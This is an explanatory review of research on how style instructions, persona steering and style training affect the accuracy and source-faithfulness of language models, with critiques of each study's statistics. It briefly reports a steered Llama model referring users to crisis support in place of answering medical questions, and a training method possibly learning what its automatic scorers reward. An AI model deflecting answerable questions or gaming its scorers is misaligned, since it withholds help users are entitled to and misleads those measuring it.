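An instruction to adopt a persona may lead a model to imitate the knowledge expected of such a person. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, avoided this by steering the model's internal activity instead. They identified neurons (small computing units inside the model) whose activity differed between texts that showed a personality trait strongly and texts that showed it weakly. While the model answered a question, they strengthened one group of these neurons and suppressed the other.

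They did this for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Setting each trait high or low gave ten personas. Each model answered every question with and without steering, from the same input and with randomness turned off, so any change in its answers must have come from the steering. The six tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

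In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personas raised scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by an average of 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten also lowered scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion lowered the average BBH score the most, by 39.5 points, from about 62% without steering to roughly 22%.

Chen and colleagues measured consistency as the share of models whose scores moved in the same direction as the average. This was 1.00 for BBH, about 0.98 for IFEval, and about 0.75 for GPQA, which tests expert knowledge, and MuSR, which tests reasoning in several steps. With only four models, 0.75 isn't much better than chance. If each model's score moved up or down at random and the average followed the majority, the expected figure would be about 0.69.

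The paired design shows that steering caused the changes, but it doesn't show that the personality traits did. Steering toward high extraversion and steering toward low extraversion both made the models better at following instructions and worse at reasoning, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the neurons, whichever trait is targeted. Steering an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would test this, but the paper reports no such control.

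Comparing the high and low settings of a trait is more informative, because both involve steering. The two settings differed by an average of about 12 points for both openness and extraversion, and by 4 for neuroticism. The kind of persona therefore seems to matter as well.

Larger models may be less affected. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning and mathematics were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on following instructions persisted. This is only one family, and none of the models tested is large by current standards. Still, a small model steered towards lyric prose might follow every instruction about form and get a subtraction wrong, such as the one that gives the river's rise of 0.6 m.

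### Brevity can cost accuracy too

Some style instructions that are neither literary nor emotional also make models less accurate. For *Phare*, a set of safety tests, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on false stories, many from satirical websites. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the election. A good answer has to say that there is no such plan. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the Italian and French governments.

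Some system prompts asked for a brief answer and others were neutral, with several wordings of each. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Brief prompts made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain why the question is mistaken.

The comparison wasn't fully paired, since most models answered 446 questions with a brief prompt and 430 with a neutral one. If the 446 questions happened to be harder, all 17 models would have looked worse with brief prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be.

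Brevity doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. The cold style in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues was also concise, and the cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Brevity may do more harm when the correct answer doesn't fit in the space available. An explanation of why a news story is false may need more room than a one-word answer such as "Paris". A very short poem about the river could also lack room to say that Friday's reading is missing, since that takes several words.

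A test of literary style could therefore include a non-literary instruction, such as "use only short sentences", to see whether any instruction that competes with accuracy has a similar effect.

The user's tone can also matter. Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting false claims when the user sounded confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to each question, with mixed results. The original Llama 3.1 8B got better at mathematics, but its score for medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

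Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant to false stories. Giskard, which develops Phare, published results from a second version in December 2025. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier (Berenstein, 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*). The comparisons included GPT-5 with GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason before answering were better at rejecting false claims stated outright, but no better with questions that assume something false. Berenstein reports no new test of brevity, so the 20% figure applies only to the older models, none of which reasoned before answering.

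## Why might style and accuracy interfere inside a model?

If asking for a style makes a model less accurate, there are three possible explanations, which could all be partly true. The model might represent style and truthfulness in overlapping ways, so that changing one also changes the other. Training a model to write pleasing answers might weaken its ability to keep to a document. Models may also learn to invent details when they write in a literary style, because the poems and novels they learn from are full of invented details.

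### Shared directions for style and truth

The most detailed case that representations of style and accuracy overlap comes from steering. Shen, Sun and colleagues (*StyliTruth*, 2026) steered models towards the language of Shakespeare or of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. They report that existing methods for this make answers much less truthful, and trace the problem to particular attention heads.

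A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. A head collects information from earlier words that may help predict the next one, such as the subject of a verb, and outputs a list of numbers, its activation. To see how each head responds to style, Shen and colleagues used about 4,000 questions, each with an ordinary answer and a Shakespearean answer that meant the same. For truth, they made 2,312 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then calculated two averages for every head:

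> style difference = average of (activation on stylised answer − activation on ordinary answer)
>
> truth difference = average of (activation on true answer − activation on false answer)

Both averages are vectors, and their cosine similarity measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At 0, adding the style difference to a head's activation doesn't move it along the truth direction.

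Many heads have little to do with style or truth, so the researchers trained probes to find the ones that do. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a single head's activation at the end of an answer. One probe predicts whether the answer is stylised, and a second predicts whether it is true. The researchers trained the probes on four-fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. They then picked the heads with the most accurate probes for each property, and some heads were picked for both.

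In these shared heads, the style and truth differences were more closely aligned than in the other heads (p = 0.01, a medium effect). The preprint, *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025), gave a p-value of 0.0011 for almost the same test statistic, 2.7. That statistic is too small to produce such a low p-value, so the later figure of 0.01 is more believable.

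The comparison uses absolute values, which hide whether each similarity is positive or negative. Pushing the model towards Shakespeare's style would make it less truthful if the similarity is negative and more truthful if it is positive. The test therefore shows that the two directions are related in some heads, but not whether the relation does harm.

### Removing the overlap

A two-dimensional example helps explain StyliTruth's remedy. Suppose that in one attention head the style direction is (1, 0) and the truth direction is (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is −0.6. Moving the activation 1 unit along the style direction also moves it 0.6 units backwards along the truth direction. Moving it forwards again along the truth direction would correct this but undo some of the style change.

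The method instead removes the part of the truth direction that lies along the style direction, which leaves (0, 0.8). A push of 0.75 straight up then adds 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 along the original truth direction, which makes up the loss without changing the style.

Real heads need more than one direction for each property. In each shared head, StyliTruth finds the 64 directions that best capture the style differences, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. It then removes the part of each truth difference that lies along those 64 directions and finds the main directions in what remains. As the model writes, StyliTruth pushes the activation along both sets of directions, adjusting the strength at each token according to how far the activation is from its average on stylised or true answers.

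The subtraction also discards some information about truth. Shen and colleagues estimate the loss as the number of style directions divided by the size of the head's output, and call it negligible. But each head in their main model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, outputs 128 numbers, so by their formula, removing 64 directions discards half the information about truth. The formula also assumes that truth overlaps with the style directions no more than a random direction would, but the method is based on the finding that it overlaps more in these heads.

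### How much truth does the style cost?

In the main test, the steered model answered TruthfulQA questions, and GPT-4o, told to ignore style, judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful. In Shakespearean English, 33.3% of answers were both truthful and informative with DRESS, the best earlier method, and 38.9% with StyliTruth.

Neither version of the paper gives the number of test questions. Every truth score in the main table is a multiple of 1/72, so there were probably only 72. If so, StyliTruth got 28 right and DRESS got 24. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 21 points. The gains on three smaller models were 10 to 14 points, so the method probably helps, but it is uncertain by how much. Some of the gain may arise because StyliTruth's truth directions came from TruthfulQA, as did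 the test questions, while DRESS steers only for style.

Neither version's main table includes an unedited model, so the table can't show how much the Shakespearean style reduced truthfulness. The conference version provides some evidence for the Chinese style, because it adds a test with the number of directions set to zero. Under the paper's formula, this means no steering. The paper leaves this unstated, but the style score was close to zero, as you would expect without steering.

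| Steering towards *Dream of the Red Chamber* | Truthful and informative | Answers, if there were 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero directions (probably the unedited model) | 68.1% | 49 |
| DRESS | 30.6% | 22 |
| StyliTruth without the subtraction | 31.9% | 23 |
| StyliTruth | 50.0% | 36 |

On this reading, the model lost more than half of its good answers under DRESS, and StyliTruth recovered about half of the lost ones. The row without the subtraction is the best evidence for the theory, because steering for style and truth together helped little until the researchers separated the two.

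But many of the lost answers weren't false. When asked in Chinese whether Apple computers can get viruses, a model steered with an older method called ITI replied with a phrase that roughly means "Who cares?" Asked what the Emancipation Proclamation did, the DRESS version answered that it was a long story. Both answers are unhelpful, but neither makes a false claim about computers or slavery. Even the paper's lead example of an untruthful answer, about whether birds can add as well as humans, is mostly garbled, and it goes on to say that birds' skill with numbers doesn't compare with the precision of man.

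As with the steered summaries and personas, some of the damage may come from pushing the heads at all, whatever the direction. Pushing the same heads equally hard in random directions would show how much.

The results also come from steering models and measuring factuality, so they may not apply to style instructions and faithfulness to a source. TruthfulQA supplies no source, and an instruction such as "make it lyrical" may not act on the same heads as a steering vector. To test whether the theory applies to instructions, one could give a model the river record, ask for lyric prose in the prompt and record its activations. If the theory applies, the activations should move backwards along the truth direction, and further in the texts that contain grounding errors.

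### Training for one goal at the cost of another

Developers train models to help with all kinds of requests and also to stick to a document when a user supplies one. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for either goal damages the other. Its models, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, came out in 2023 and are weak by current standards, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it did measure faithfulness to a supplied source.

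Researchers first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from passages and to summarise news articles, with prompts that forbade any new information. They then trained it on general requests and replies, including many ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Faithfulness in summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, according to an entailment model that compared each sentence with the source. Faithfulness fell only a little when the model just had to copy a phrase from the passage.

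The general replies averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries, and the model's answers got longer after training on the general replies. Longer answers lost more faithfulness, but answers no longer than the reference answer also lost a lot, so length wasn't the whole cause.

Conversely, training on the tasks with sources made a model worse at following instructions. Vicuna-7B is LLaMA-7B after training on ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers trained it further on those tasks, its rating for following instructions fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

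LLaMA-7B may have forgotten how to stay faithful to a source, without any conflict between the two goals. Wu and colleagues had removed every general example that came with a source text, to keep the two kinds of data apart, so the model got no practice at faithfulness in the second stage. The results of training Vicuna-7B on both kinds of data at once support this explanation.

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness, copied phrases | Following instructions |
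|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with sources | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Both kinds, then RESET | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Mixing removed most of the conflict, though Wu and colleagues describe the approach as far from ideal. The mixed model was almost as faithful as the specialised one and followed instructions nearly as well as the original.

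RESET, the researchers' own remedy, starts with the mixed model, which writes several answers to each training example at different levels of randomness. Automatic judges score every answer. The total is the task score plus twice the score for faithfulness, or for following instructions if the example has no source. The researchers then train the model on the best answer to each example. The version in the table was trained on only 2,000 of these answers.

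Wu and colleagues used the same automatic scorers to choose RESET's training answers and to measure the final result, so RESET may partly have taught the model what the scorers reward. They acknowledge this risk and tested on some unfamiliar datasets, but with the same scorers. An entailment model also tends to give high scores to sentences copied from the source, and a model can't write a lyrical river report by copying a table.

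The general training data mixed creative writing with many other kinds of request. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the creative examples from those that call for knowledge of the world. Until someone does this, the experiment can't show whether training on creative writing is particularly harmful.

### Training for style alone

In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write in combinations of styles, such as negative and formal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many texts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The model completed four-word openings, and classifiers scored the results for style. The score did not depend on whether the text was true.

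Some of the openings came from Wikipedia, so many of the completions made factual claims. De Langis and colleagues checked 60 of these completions by hand. The original model made a true claim in 30% of them, and the versions trained for style changed those claims about 11.7% of the time. The original model made a false claim in another 35%, and the trained versions changed those claims 65% of the time. Most of the rest made no factual claim.

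For one opening, the original model described Jo Weldon as a burlesque performer, while the positive and formal version called her the founder of "Heritage Academies". The description of Alan Thomas changed from an Australian footballer to a composer, a Scottish footballer, an English footballer or an actor, depending on the style.

A model that is guessing gives different answers on different runs, so changed answers alone don't show that style training rewrites a model's knowledge. If the researchers had run the original model twice, it might well have given Alan Thomas two different jobs. The large gap between 11.7% and 65% fits with guessing, because a model should repeat facts it knows well and vary the ones it makes up. The check also counted changed claims, and a changed claim can be an improvement if the original was false. Settling this question, like the dispute over fine-tuning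 for warmth, requires a comparison with a model that had similar training without the change of style.

### Do models learn to invent from literature?

In the lyrical writing that models learn from, rivers often appear with willows, mist or loss, and a sentence that mentions rain often goes on to say what the rain did. Almost none of the writers had to stick to a gauge record. So once a model has started a lyrical sentence about the river, an invented willow may be a likely continuation, even with the record in the prompt.

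According to this hypothesis, the register itself makes invention more likely. That differs from the idea that models take "make it lyrical" as permission to invent, because a model could have the habit without any instruction to misread. A good test would therefore leave the instruction out. The researcher gives a model the river record followed by a few lines of report, written plainly in one case and lyrically in the other, and compares how probable the model finds the same unsupported claim as the next phrase:

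> shift = log P(claim | record, lyrical opening) − log P(claim | record, plain opening)

The unsupported claim could be "because of Wednesday's rain". The researcher would also have to calculate the shift for supported claims of similar length and wording, such as "after Wednesday's rain" for the rise on Thursday, because a lyrical opening might make any long phrase more likely. The hypothesis would gain support if the lyrical opening raises the likelihood of the unsupported claims more than that of the supported ones.

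A second test would use fine-tuning. A researcher could commission two sets of lyrical reports on the same records, equally rich in metaphor. The writers would base every claim in one set on the records, and freely invent scenery, causes and feelings in the other. The researcher would then fine-tune a copy of the model on each set. If the copy trained on the grounded set wrote equally lyrical reports with fewer errors than the other, the habit of inventing details would come from the training examples and not from lyrical language itself.

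Each genre should also produce its own kinds of error. A model should add losses that aren't in the source when writing an elegy, threats when writing a ghost story, and plants and animals when writing pastoral verse. If every genre produced the same mixture of errors as an ordinary paraphrase, we would need a different explanation.

Some existing results fit the hypothesis without testing it. Models rewriting science as news used the stock phrases of science journalism, which overstate certainty, and the chatty product advertisements described earlier contain invented testimonials that a system could learn from. Some of the Shakespearean answers printed by Shen and colleagues give invented causes. In one, the DRESS version of the model wrote that Apple computers were once safe from viruses because they were made "of a metal that could not be wrought by man". Archaic prose seems to encourage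 such inventions, but Shen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures and printed no plain answers from the same model for comparison.

The experiment by de Langis and colleagues provides more systematic evidence of how styles go together. Text that is both negative and formal was the rarest of their four combinations, in both human writing and the original model's output, and the hardest to train for. After training, 37.5% of the texts meant to be negative and formal had both qualities, compared with 70.3% of those meant to be positive and formal. Training for some traits also introduced unrequested ones. For example, texts from the negative and formal model expressed more anger than those from the negative and informal one.

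If models learn traits in bundles, lyrical and strictly sourced writing may be hard for them to produce because so few people write that way. This is only an analogy, since sourcing wasn't one of the traits in the experiment. The evidence also comes from just four combinations, and the training penalized large departures from the original model, which would itself tend to suppress rare combinations.

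### Can a model be expressive and faithful at once?

A conflict between style and accuracy that training or habit created need not be permanent, and some researchers claim their methods improve both at once. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Si and colleagues worked on chatbots that answer from a supplied passage. These chatbots often either contradict the passage or recite it without responding to what the user said.

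Their method, CoDe, changes how the model chooses each token. The model makes two predictions, one with the passage in its prompt and one without, and CoDe mixes the raw scores behind them:

> mixed score = α × (score with the passage) + (1 − α) × (score without it)

The weight α depends on how confident each prediction is and how much the two disagree. If both are equally confident and the method's scale factor is 1, α is 0.5 when the predictions are identical and rises to about 0.7 when they have nothing in common. The passage therefore counts for more when it conflicts with what the model would have written without it. A second step re-ranks the leading candidate tokens, favouring those that resemble something in the passage or draw the model's attention to it. In the paper's example, this changes the length of Michael Jordan's career from 14 seasons to the 15 given in the passage.

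Yang and colleagues compared CoDe with ten other ways of choosing tokens. The table shows some of their results for Llama 2 7B on FaithDial, a set of conversations with supplied passages. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, top-k sampling picks at random from the most likely tokens, and context-aware decoding amplifies the passage's influence. Diversity measures how little the wording repeats. Scores in the last column are higher for replies that use the passage's content without copying long stretches of it.

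| Method | Replies judged faithful | Diversity | Use without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 75.3% | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 90.4% | 29.2 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 |

CoDe was as faithful as the most cautious method and nearly as varied as random sampling. It copied about as much as greedy decoding. Five people compared 200 sets of replies. They preferred CoDe's replies for naturalness 1.5 times as often as they preferred the greedy ones, and they also found CoDe's replies more faithful.

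Some of the trade-off remains. Without the re-ranking step, CoDe's score for using the passage without copying rose to 33.9, but the share of faithful replies fell to 85.5%. Turning up a model's randomness to get livelier prose can also reduce faithfulness. Top-k sampling alone lowered it by more than 11 points, with no change of style in the prompt.

Expressiveness in this study means natural, varied conversation, which is much easier to combine with facts than metaphor is. CoDe gets its natural phrasing from the prediction made without the passage. That prediction supplies a friendly opening such as "Wow" in a chat about basketball, but in a poem about the river it would probably add willows that the passage doesn't mention, and the re-ranking step would have to keep them out.

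Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, approached the question from the other side. They took three methods designed to reduce hallucination and measured what each did to creativity in programming and story writing. They had expected all three to make models less creative, but the effects differed:

- *Chain of Verification* has the model draft an answer, write questions that check it, answer them and then revise the draft. The variety of wording in stories rose by about 5–8% in two Llama models and 2% in Mistral 7B.
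- *DoLa* subtracts the predictions of an early layer from those of the last layer, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges later. Variety in stories fell by about 8% in the smallest Llama model and by 2–3% in the other two.
- *Retrieval* adds relevant documents to the prompt. The researchers tried it only on programming, where it had little consistent effect.

The percentages measure relative changes in variety, not literary quality or accuracy, and the stories weren't based on a source. Even so, the results count against the idea that curbing invention necessarily makes writing duller.

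Banerjee and colleagues suspected that DoLa was subtracting something useful. They trained probes on a model's activations to predict whether its solution to a programming problem would be creative, and probes on the early layers predicted this best. When they strengthened the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened the five least associated with it, Llama and Qwen models used more novel techniques and still solved the problems about as well. In StyliTruth's probes, truth was easiest to detect in the middle layers, while style was detectable throughout. The two studies used different models and tasks, but both suggest that at least part of what makes writing inventive can be separated from what makes it accurate.

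Of these methods, Chain of Verification would be the easiest to try on a lyrical report because it needs only prompts. The model could draft its river poem, generate questions about whether the water stayed warm and whether anyone recorded herons, look up the answers in the record, and revise. But it might replace "hoarding its warmth" with "the water cooled from 14 to 11 °C" and turn the poem into a plain report.
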